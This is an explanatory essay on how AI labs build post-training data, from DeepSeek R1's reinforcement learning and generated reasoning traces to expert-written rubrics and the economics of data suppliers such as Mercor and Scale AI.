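DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a model could get much better at mathematics without any worked solutions. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. During training its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

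R1-Zero still depended on expert work. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Many came from exams and programming contests, where people had already written the problems and determined the answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it couldn't easily check them.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, by fine-tuning the pre-trained model on a small starter set of reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. To make the set, it collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero attempt each several times, and kept readable attempts with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of these traces in a more conversational style. Another model then rewrote more of them in the same style, and people checked the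 results. The reasoning in the starter set therefore came from a model, and people mostly edited it.

After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek built a much larger training set. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes about 600,000 reasoning examples, which the model generated and DeepSeek filtered for correct answers. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, role-play and other general tasks. DeepSeek fine-tuned on all of these examples and finished with more reinforcement learning.

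| Stage | AIME 2024 (percent) | Following instructions (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, no starter set | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| After the starter set | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| After fine-tuning on the large generated set | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 |

After training on the starter set alone, the model scored 19 points below R1-Zero on mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the set's small size. The set made the model much better at following instructions, and reinforcement learning then closed most of the mathematics gap. DeepSeek says it used the starter set mainly for product reasons, and the scores are consistent with that.

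Starter sets have since become common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of post-training, reports that Alibaba followed a similar recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models. The overview puts DeepSeek's starter set at more than 100,000 examples, but DeepSeek's own report gives a figure only in the thousands.

DeepSeek also used distillation, training several smaller models to imitate R1's output. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that one of them, with 14 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion, scored 70.6 percent on the same AIME. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's statement that reinforcement learning on a small model "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". Developers of small models therefore have good reason to take traces from a strong model, which may belong to a rival that tries to hide its traces.

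### What a generated trace costs

*PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of what trajectories cost. The researchers wanted to train small models to answer questions by calling a series of tools. One question asked for the area of a nature reserve near a certain tribe, divided by the birth year of the scientist who discovered oxygen. An untrained model failed to find the reserve, substituted another one and got 57.70 instead of 865.55.

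A large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, generated most of the traces. Software ran each tool call, and the researchers kept a trace only if it reached the reference answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then divided the harder passages of reasoning into segments. Usage fees were $44.59 for generation and $55.09 for segmentation, or $99.68 in all, which is about five cents for each of the 2,099 traces in the final training set.

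That figure excludes the traces that a second teacher model supplied where the first had failed, the 65 hours on H200 processors (a type of AI chip) used to train one of the small models, and the researchers' own time. The largest omission is probably the starting material. A public dataset supplied the questions, the working tools and the reference answers, and without those answers, sorting good traces from bad would have cost more. A lab that wanted similar traces for hospital billing or ship insurance would first have to pay someone to build the tasks.

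Cheap traces also need careful use. Training a 4-billion-parameter model simply to imitate this set lowered its average over three tests from 25.9 to 22.7 percent. Du and colleagues suggest that imitation ties a model to one approach when several would work. Their method has the model attempt problems without seeing the traces, and uses the traces only to calculate how to adjust the model. It also phases out direct imitation of the reasoning during training. This method reached 35.8 percent, compared with 32.7 percent for the best competing method, which used reinforcement learning without full traces.

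### Do small sets teach or elicit?

Two projects in 2025 suggested that very few traces might be enough to improve a model's reasoning. The s1 project chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, each with a model-written trace. Its 32-billion-parameter model improved strongly on competition mathematics after fine-tuning on them. LIMO ("less is more for reasoning") reported a similar result from about 800 examples. It proposed that the model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training and that the examples showed it how to use that knowledge. This is a more modest claim than that a thousand good traces can teach a model to reason.

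An experiment with the s1 data supports the modest reading. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the middle of the traces and kept the beginning and the end. A model trained on the shortened traces averaged 75.2 percent on three tests, compared with 73.5 percent for one trained on the full traces. If the model had been learning the argument step by step, removing steps should have lowered its scores. The gain is too small to mean much, since it amounts to about one extra correct answer on the 30 AIME questions. Both ends of the traces did matter, though, because keeping only one of them lowered a smaller model's average by 3 to 7 points.

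*Hint Tuning* similarly found that a model learned better from traces it had generated itself than from traces by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, apparently because its own traces reinforced "patterns already latent in the model". Adding data beyond about 1,000 examples helped little. However, some of the models had already learned from R1's traces, so the results are stronger evidence about refining a reasoning model than about making one.

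R1-Zero fits this view too. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore been trained on many reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began.

There is some evidence that reasoning traces can teach a model new habits. In *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model verified its work after training with either of two methods that used a stronger model's traces, a habit the base model hadn't shown. A method that used only the first half of each trace didn't produce the habit, probably because verification tends to come near the end. The model's behaviour did change, but the evidence for verification is the appearance of words such as "verify", and the base model may already have had the habit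 but shown it too rarely to appear in the sampled outputs.

Both sides can agree to test whether the untrained model ever succeeds over many attempts. If it does, filtering and reinforcement learning can make it succeed more often, and a few traces may speed this up. If it never does, there are no successes to select, and the missing knowledge has to come from outside the model. In the acidosis case from *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model that always gives the full textbook dose of sodium bicarbonate won't discover from its own attempts that the dose is dangerous. Someone who knows this has to put it into a trace, a reference answer or a rubric.

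The results from s1 and LIMO therefore don't carry over easily to professional work. Both concern mathematics and similar subjects, which textbooks and websites cover thoroughly. Far less public text explains how an underwriter prices an unusual ship, so a model may need to learn much more from traces on that subject, and a thousand may not be enough.

### What experts leave out

Few researchers ask experts to write down their reasoning at scale, though that is the obvious way to capture anything experts know that models don't. *COGTRL* (2026), which trains models to assist with scientific research, used reasoning traces written by GPT-4o because human-written ones would have taken too much labour.

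Experts are also poor at describing what they do. With practice, steps that once needed thought become automatic, and experts leave them out of their explanations without noticing. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) compared reasoning about fiction that an expert wrote alone with reasoning the same expert produced in conversation with a questioner. Three AI models rated how natural the reasoning was, giving the conversations an average of 4.80 and the solo writing 1.30. The solo writing packed in more information. The study had only 20 samples of each kind, Zou and Xu were the questioner and the expert, and the ratings measure how the text reads, not what a model learns from it.

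A larger experiment suggests that watching experts can work better than asking them how they decide. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, along with experienced teachers' replies to the pupils' mistakes, and had it work out how the teachers decided what to say. About 450 people with no experience of teaching mathematics then wrote their own replies. Without guidance, their replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on a ten-point scale. Guidance based on interviews with expert tutors cut the gap to 0.43, and the guidance GPT-4o drew from the conversations closed it.

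The advantage over the interviews was mostly that the replies were more caring. They were not clearly more useful, and GPT-4o did the scoring. Cho and colleagues also tested only guidance for people and prompts for a model, not training. Still, the experts' replies contained something that the experts had underplayed when describing their method. This is a reason to prefer records of what experts do, including those that companies capture at work, over essays in which experts describe it.

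None of these studies directly compared the two kinds of trace by training two copies of one model on the same questions, one with experts' traces and the other with a model's. The case for model-written traces therefore rests mainly on cost, convenience and the results of training recipes such as DeepSeek's.

Traces written by models may not show how the model reached its answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped the links between steps in 1,260 traces from five models. In the reasoning models, most of the wrong steps played no part in deriving the final answer. The written argument also didn't match measurements of which steps actually influenced later ones.

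This makes steps harder to mark. The models in the study caught an error and corrected it a few lines later about 19 times per trace. Under the 2023 scoring rule, one wrong step gives the whole solution a low score, so the reasoning in the table that tries 7, checks it and arrives at 14 would score badly. An expert who marks such a trace has to judge both whether an error occurred and whether it was later corrected.

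A fluent trace can also mislead readers. DeepSeek found that users prefer first-person reasoning, so it wrote R1's starter set that way, and R1 tends to reason in the first person as a result. DeepSeek warns that this style reflects its own design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

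## Why labs pay for experts, and what models can now do instead

Models can write reasoning traces for a few cents each, but labs still pay specialists for tasks, answers and grading criteria. The case for paying them rests on four premises:

1. Labs have used most of the good public text, and that text records the results of work more than the process.
2. Reinforcement learning improves a model most where something can grade its attempts.
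3. Outside code and mathematics, only specialists can write the tasks and the grading.
4. Models can't yet do this for themselves.

The conclusion needs all four, and the last is the likeliest to become false as models improve.

### How much public text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and repeated training on the same text. They expected labs to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, they had made a now outdated estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which they predicted labs would use up by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated books and papers, which increased the estimated stock about fivefold.

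Leading labs rarely disclose how much text they use, but some open projects do. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Four were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them written by AI models. The remaining roughly 12 trillion are a small part of the estimated stock of human-written text, so the team began using machine-written text long before it could have run out of human text.

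Labs can also get more from the text they have. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave models of at most 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that would normally suit their size, then had another model rephrase it or recast it in forms such as questions and answers. Rewriting the text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as repeating the originals. However, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) cites an experiment with more than a thousand small models in which the best mixtures were about 30 percent rephrased text, and rephrased text alone did worse than natural text.

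Specialists couldn't write enough to fill a shortage of this size. Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. If each of them wrote 1,000 words a day, they would need over four years to match the 10 trillion tokens that models wrote for K2-Horizon. The volume of expert data is negligible, so labs must want it for its content.

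The second half of the premise is stronger. A court publishes its judgment, but the law firm keeps the drafts, the abandoned arguments and the partner's comments in the margin. Rewriting the published text can't recover any of this. Yu and Xiong rewarded their rewriting model for staying faithful to its source, so the training didn't encourage it to add what the source left out. Foody says models lack knowledge of how people do a task and of how a particular company does it. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because he sells both kinds of knowledge, but it is easy to think of examples.

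### Why a finer grade helps

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work out how often a whole group of attempts earns the same reward, and is therefore wasted, when the only grades are pass and fail. If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts and makes G attempts at each task, then

chance of a wasted group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

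If a model succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts at a task, 43 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success and are wasted. At a 1 percent success rate, 92 percent are wasted. Pass-or-fail grading therefore fails most often on the hard tasks that a lab most wants its model to learn. Giving partial credit can make many of these groups useful.

Bansal and colleagues work at the investment company Vanguard, which buys AI tools and doesn't sell training data. They trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts scored about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained each score. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, which another model applied throughout training. The share of groups of rewrites that contained any difference to learn from was 44 percent under this reward, compared with 6.5 percent under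 a pass-or-fail reward. The search system's results improved by up to 6 percent.

The new reward also included an automatic measure of where the right passages appeared in the results, so the gain can't all be attributed to the experts. The questions also covered general knowledge, whereas Vanguard's interest is in finance. Still, the experiment shows how much a hundred expert judgements can contribute.

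Published recipes for larger models also depend on having a way to grade work in each field. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate model for each of several fields, first on examples from that field and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on that field's criteria for success. DeepSeek then trains a single model on what the separate models learned. The K2-Horizon team did something similar for its largest model in search, knowledge work, tool use, science and following instructions.

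### Which occupations have tests

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates how much work existing benchmarks cover. It starts from a US government list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks in which models have to do a piece of work, and had a model match every prompt to the tasks it resembles. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5 percent, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task.

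The benchmarks' coverage is very uneven. It reaches 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 5 of 7 in law, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Occupations with a large total wage bill are better covered. The benchmarks cover many of the tasks that lawyers do but almost none of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI.

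Mercor sells the tests and training data that would fill these gaps, so a low count is good for its business. It acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look worse than it is. It also left out tests that the best models already pass, and limited how many it took from each group of occupations. It claims that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, but those tasks include a great deal of physical work, such as roofing, that software benchmarks could not test.

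The map also can't show that specialists have to write the missing tests, only that few people have published any. Medicine offers some direct evidence. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics for the same HealthBench conversations and found that the models often caught the general intent but missed the detailed, clinically grounded criteria. Models that saw rubrics for similar questions came closer to the physicians' versions, and models trained on the human rubrics came closer still. So specialists seem to be necessary at the start, but a lab may not need them for every new question.

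### Why mathematics is a special case

AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics, but labs still pay accountants to write exercises. Much of the difference is that software can check mathematical proofs. Once someone has stated a theorem in a formal language, a proof checker can accept or reject any attempted proof with little computation, using only the statement and the rules of logic. A model can therefore try thousands of approaches and learn from the few that pass, without a mathematician having to read the failures.

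Wedding speeches, brand names and slide decks have no such checker, because people judge them by taste. A model can grade them instead, but training then pulls the work towards whatever that model favours. *Writer-R1* (2026) shows that the results also depend on how a model arrives at its grading criteria. Training lowered the score slightly, by 0.006, when the model wrote the criteria for a piece of writing in one go, but raised it by 0.091 when the model built them up in stages.

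Models can't deduce local rules they have never seen, however well they reason. For example, a hospital might discharge hip patients only after a physiotherapist has watched them climb stairs, but it could just as sensibly have chosen a different rule. The lab has to get the rule from someone who works there or from the hospital's records.

In other work, the outcome that shows whether a judgment was good comes years later, when the borrower repays the loan or the bridge needs its first major repair. An experienced banker's opinion of a loan is a sometimes poor substitute for that outcome. Models could eventually judge such work better than experts by learning from many recorded outcomes, which would shift demand from expert opinions to records.

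The clearest test of whether the success in mathematics carries over would be to train two copies of a model for the same profession, one on experts' tasks and criteria and the other on material that models had made without experts' help. Professionals who had written none of the training material would judge the copies' work without knowing which copy produced it, and researchers would also check outcomes where they exist. If the copies did equally well in several professions, including some with little public text, the fourth premise would be false.

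Training in one field where machines can check the answers already carries over to some extent to others. *K2-Horizon* reports that training its smaller models to code worked better when they had first trained on mathematics. The same report also suggests that labs may be able to manage without commissioned experts. The team released software that lets anyone regenerate the later training data, and its largest model beat four other open models on a test of using software tools. That model's main weakness was expert-level science, where one would expect a shortage of expert data to show, although it was also smaller than most of its rivals.

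### Models as annotators

The simplest way to replace an expert is to give a model the expert's instructions and have it label the data. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, using 1,000 multiple-choice items from finance, law and biomedicine. Experts had already agreed on the right labels, and each model received the same written guidelines. Four ordinary models averaged 64 to 69 percent accuracy. They scored 84 to 87 percent on contract clauses, but only 43 to 47 percent on another legal dataset.

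Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Models trained to reason at length did only slightly better than the others, and the difference was mostly within the range of chance. Letting three models discuss their answers helped more, though one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

These models are now old, and today's would probably score higher. Tseng and colleagues also compared the models with an agreed answer rather than with individual experts, who would sometimes disagree with it too. The finding about reasoning will probably last longer than the scores, because when a guideline doesn't settle a borderline case, more reasoning won't reveal how its writers would have classified it.

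A newer study uses those borderline cases to decide where experts should spend their time. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with transcripts of mathematics tutoring. The job was to give each of the tutor's remarks one of 30 labels, such as the teaching move it made or none at all. Six models from six companies labelled 6,595 remarks using an early version of the experts' codebook, the document that defines the labels. The researchers then measured how much the models disagreed about each remark:

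disagreement = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the labels chosen) / log₂ 6

Here p is the share of the six models that chose a given label. The score is 0 if all six agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. An even split between two labels scores 0.39.

Two experts each labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained their choices, which took 2.8 hours on average. A model rewrote the codebook to fit their explanations. The researchers tested each version by having the six models label 4,032 other remarks, whose labels the experts had already agreed on.

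| Codebook the models used | Correct labels (percent) |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4 |
| Rewritten by a model alone | 53.1 |
| Model's rewrite, checked and edited by experts | 52.0 to 53.7 |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to a model's questions | 55.2 to 60.5 |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9 |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8 |

The model working alone achieved nothing, which supports the fourth premise. A few hours of experts' time then achieved more than the experts' own revisions had in six months, which is bad for anyone who sells that time by the hour. Experts helped far more by deciding hard cases than by checking a model's draft, which is common but was close to useless.

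However, the two experts already knew the project when they began those three hours. They had each spent about 300 hours on the wider project, by their own estimate, and had produced the answers used in the test. He and colleagues studied only this one project. The method also misses any case that all six models get wrong in the same way, because such a case is never sent to an expert.

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of different annotators. Crowdworkers, students, a model and an expert labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, they recorded what each sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was favourable. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the subject. The scores below are for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B,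 trained separately on each set of labels.

| Annotator | Cost per sentence | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, three per sentence | £0.41 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students, three per sentence | Course credit | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3, an open-weight model | $0.0025 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | No price given | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the easier task, the choice of annotator hardly matters, so it makes sense to use a model that costs a quarter of a cent. On the harder task, the expert's labels were about 5 points better than the model's. GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading commercial model, would have cost about $0.36 a sentence, which removes most of the saving over crowd workers.

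The "expert" was a PhD student who corrected existing labels, keeping 1,333 of them and changing or removing 102. Labelling from scratch would have taken much longer. Restaurant reviews need no professional knowledge, so the study is better evidence about careful labelling than about expertise. Still, it is plausible that in professional work, too, paying for skill makes little difference on simple labels and much more on intricate ones.

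### Models as writers of criteria

Writing rubrics is a harder test for models than labeling, because the writer has to decide what matters. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) gave models 1,147 pairs of answers and asked which was better. Models built to write and apply their own criteria chose correctly about 58 percent of the time. With criteria written by people, accuracy rose by about 27 percentage points. Having the models write more criteria did little to close the gap.

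Most of what the models missed was implied in the request but not stated. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs places to rest, even if the request doesn't mention them.

The gap is real but probably overstates people's advantage over models. Zhang and colleagues selected many pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and such pairs mislead models. The requests also came mostly from general conversation, coding and science. On the other hand, the researchers came from universities and the technology company Tencent, and had no expert work to sell.

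A good rubric for judging answers is also not necessarily a good one for training. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* trained the same small model with rubrics from several sources. Training with the benchmark's own criteria didn't always give the best results, even though those criteria matched the final test. Criteria written by Google's Gemini led to the highest score on a science exam. A rubric can be accurate but too coarse to distinguish between mediocre attempts, which training depends on.

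Other results support machine-written criteria. *ARES* (2026) found that rubrics written automatically for each question gave better average results than asking a model for an overall mark. *RubricArmor* (2026) used model-written rubrics for 2,000 ordinary chat requests and improved all three models it trained. But GPT-4.1 was the judge, so the improvement may partly reflect preferences that models share.

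*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Handshake AI, a company that sells expert work. The system drafts several rubrics for a task, picks the one that best separates good answers from bad, fills gaps and removes shallow criteria. Its scores agreed with those from experts' rubrics 9 percent better than the best rival method's, and a model trained on its rubrics did 4.5 percent better on HealthBench than one trained on the rival's. Both comparisons are with other automatic methods, so they don't show how much a lab would lose by dropping the experts. But Handshake is evidently preparing for customers who don't want to pay for experts to write every rubric.

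### What expert data adds

Few direct measurements of the benefit exist, and most are small. The best comparison in medicine is still Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment, in which rubrics written by physicians did about as well as rubrics a model derived from reference answers. The result is easier to believe because Scale AI supplies expert data and the finding does little to help its sales.

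*Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on a few hundred prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. The model's score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers had used those same prompts to pick the best of ten saved versions. In a further check, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be chance.

Low scores on difficult tests can't replace such measurements, though advocates of expert data often use them that way. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports that the strongest model it tested met every expert criterion on only 40.4 percent of tasks. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it doesn't show that training on experts' criteria would produce it, or that cheaper data wouldn't.

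There is even less evidence of transfer between professions. If training on legal work also made a model better at auditing, a lab could buy data for a few fields and get the others almost free. DeepSeek and the K2-Horizon team both trained separate models for different fields before combining them, which suggests that they didn't expect training in one field to be enough for the others. But they may have done this only for convenience, since separate teams can then work at the same time. The fields were also as broad as "science" and "knowledge work", so their approach is little evidence of whether learning tax law makes a model better at insurance.

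Labs presumably have better measurements than anyone has published, and they keep buying expert data, which is some evidence that it's useful. But a lab may also buy because its rivals do, or because it can easily afford a few million dollars and would rather spend them than find out whether it needs the data.

### More experts or fewer

Foody predicts that demand for specialised knowledge will compound as models improve. He said this while announcing that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion, a valuation that depends on his being right. But his reasoning is sound, if incomplete. A model learns nothing more from a task it always passes, so as models improve, labs must look for harder tasks and the rarer people who can write them. As models become useful in more occupations, labs and businesses also have reason to pay for training in fields they used to ignore.

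There is also evidence for the opposite forecast, that tasks written and graded by AI will shrink the market. Vanguard needed about 100 graded examples, and the tutoring project needed 120 decisions. A model can apply each of those judgements to thousands of cases, and a supplier that does this well may need fewer experts for the same revenue. Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, though this doesn't measure how many contractors the models replace.

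The two forecasts are partly compatible, because one concerns how many fields need experts and the other how many hours each field needs. On present evidence, the hours per field will fall quickly, because models can already do most of the labelling and much of the drafting. That leaves experts to supply the right answer where the textbook misleads, state unpublished rules, and decide cases on which models disagree. A lab might want only a few days of this work from any one person, so Mercor could keep five million experts busy only if they came from far more occupations than today's benchmarks cover.

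## How expert data is made, checked and priced

An order for expert data usually starts when a lab finds a weakness in its model. The journalist Josh Dzieza (2026) gives chemistry as an example in *你可能會是下個目標*, a repost of his feature for The Verge. The lab pays a supplier to find chemists, who write tasks until there are enough for a batch. The supplier then pauses the project while the lab checks how the batch affects its model. If the lab wants more, it often wants something slightly different, such as organic chemistry only, and the supplier drops the chemists who don't fit.

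### One order from start to finish

The lab specifies how hard the tasks should be as well as their subject. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at labs and environment companies for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never passes, a second expert can show that the task is possible by solving it without seeing the answer. Once the model passes about 70 percent of the time, the lab may replace the task with a harder one.

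Someone also has to divide a broad field into parts. Foody said in *Feeding the machine* that a data project on consulting would start by listing the industries consultants work in, then the kinds of consulting in each, then the kinds of report each kind produces. According to people in the data business, labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run.

The supplier then recruits experts. Mercor interviews candidates on camera, using an AI that asks about details in their CVs. For the project on Chinese law mentioned earlier, 周 reports that applicants sat two AI interviews and then did a paid trial. Successful candidates typically sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. An extra AI interview costs almost nothing, so the supplier has little reason to limit the number. One worker applied for dozens of Mercor projects and was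 accepted for three.

Some Mercor projects run on a system called RL Studio, which divides people into writers and reviewers. The writer creates a task, and the reviewer approves it or sends it back with comments. On some projects the writer must also produce a "stumper", a request that the lab's current model gets wrong. This is difficult because a model that solves advanced physics problems may fail at ordinary tasks, such as giving directions for changing trains. *Feeding the machine* reports that a rubric often takes ten hours or more.

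The most elaborate projects create an imaginary company. Mercor gives a team of consultants or bankers email accounts, calendars and a chat system, and asks them to produce a hundred or more documents. One team's fictional mining company was considering a move into data centres. A second team uses the documents to write tasks the model fails, along with the answers and rubrics.

The lab then checks a sample and may train on the batch before it orders more. It pays the supplier by the task or by the project, and the supplier pays the experts by the hour or by the finished piece. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, notes that Chinese platforms often pay only after accepting the work, while American ones generally pay on submission. If the lab's new instructions make each task take longer to write, the supplier's original quote no longer covers the cost. Dzieza found that suppliers respond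 by cutting pay or rushing the workers.

AI now does much of the hiring, timekeeping and grading. Mercor told Time magazine that AI graders agreed with human reviewers 89 percent of the time on its APEX benchmarks. People still set the specification and write most of the material. Kourabi and Patel (2026) found in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that humans wrote most rubrics as of January. Suppliers generally forbid their experts to use AI because they are selling human knowledge.

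### How the suppliers compare

Most of the large suppliers began as other kinds of business, and this still affects how they find people. The figures below come mainly from *Feeding the machine* and two Chinese accounts of the industry, 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) and 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*. "Annualised" revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Supplier | Revenue or valuation | Is the revenue gross? | How it finds experts |
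|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion revenue in 2024 | Not stated | Selective recruitment to its own platform, Data Annotation Tech |
| Mercor | $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026; $20 billion valuation in November 2026 | Yes | Job listings, referral bonuses and AI interviews |
| Scale AI | $870 million revenue in 2024; valuation above $29 billion in 2025 | Not stated | Crowd platform, plus a programme for scientists and engineers |
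| Turing | – | – | Software engineers from its earlier staffing business |
| Handshake AI | Above $150 million annualised in November 2025 | Not stated | Students and graduates on its job site |
| micro1 | $100 million annualised in July 2025; valuation of $500 million under negotiation | Not stated | AI interviews, as in its earlier staffing business |
| AfterQuery | $3.2 billion valuation reported in September 2026, up from $300 million in April | – | – |

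Gross revenue is everything customers pay, before the supplier pays its experts. Two suppliers that do the same amount of business can therefore report very different revenue if one counts only what it keeps after paying them. The figures are also uncertain in other ways. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, about 60 percent more than the figure in the table. Most of the 2025 figures are probably far below current revenue.

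In an interview with the podcast 硅谷101, published by 钛媒体, Scale AI researcher He Yunzhong (何允中) said that every supplier has to choose between quality and flexibility. Full-time staff do better work, but a supplier can't quickly replace chemists with architects if a lab changes its request. Crowd workers give the supplier that flexibility, but the quality of their work varies, so the supplier has to spend more on checking it. He says checking is his employer's strength. Handshake AI has moved towards permanent staff and employs about 800 experts full time, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026).

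### Mercor's accounts

Mercor's finances are the best documented, because journalists obtained documents the company had prepared for investors. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that build foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which summarises the same report, adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and that its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, was 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

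Two thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, which leaves a little over $200 million for six months. That has to cover Mercor's offices, its own employees and any other costs it doesn't count as direct. The papers as reported don't give a final profit.

Headlines usually quote a larger number, annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, repeats Foody's statement that this figure passed $2 billion in June, and the research firm Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion at the end of October. The June figure implies revenue of about $167 million that month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. At October's rate and a 33 percent margin, Mercor would keep about $1 billion a year after direct costs. The $20 billion valuation is nearly 7 times annualised gross revenue at that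 rate and about 20 times what Mercor would keep.

Part of the $750 million that Mercor raised in November went to employees who sold shares, so the business received less than that in new money. The company hasn't disclosed how much went to the employees.

Mercor told potential investors that its gross revenue would reach nearly $69 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 56 percent. It expects 57 percent of that revenue to come from very large ordinary companies and less than a third from makers of foundation models. Revenue would have to more than double every year for four years from October's rate to reach that total. *Feeding the machine* estimates that the whole industry's customers spent roughly $10 billion in 2025. Mercor made the forecast to attract investors, and nothing in the accounts so far shows that ordinary companies will buy on that scale.

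Mercor could move towards the forecast margin by selling some datasets to more than one lab, which would spread the cost of the experts' time over several sales. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at the company, told 硅星人 that it makes some datasets for one lab alone and may deliver others to several. Using AI for more of the reviewing would also raise the margin. Both changes would reduce the experts' share of revenue. At a 56 percent margin, experts could get at most 44 cents of each dollar, compared with about 67 cents now.

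### What the data costs

Some of the prices below are what labs pay suppliers and others are what suppliers pay workers, because few sources give both for the same job. Dollar equivalents use a rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Item | Price | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| An hour of tagging videos for Meta, 2025 | $21, later $16 | Supplier pays worker |
| An hour of work on Chinese law | $70 to $80 | Supplier pays worker |
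| An hour of a financial adviser's work, 2026 | $90 to $150 | Supplier pays worker |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Lab pays supplier |
| A copy of a website for agents to practise on | About $20,000 | Lab pays supplier |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Lab pays supplier |
| **China** | | |
| One question and answer in law, medicine or programming | 50 yuan ($7) | Lab pays supplier |
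| One record that includes a user's behaviour | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) | Lab pays supplier |
| One work task with every step recorded | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | Lab pays supplier |

The adviser's rate comes from InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026), which describes a Mercor listing for people to check how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's risk tolerance and plans withdrawals in retirement. Barber and Denain give the prices for tasks and for the Slack copy. Kourabi and Patel give the website price and add that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such sites. A lab usually buys an environment once and can reuse it for later models.

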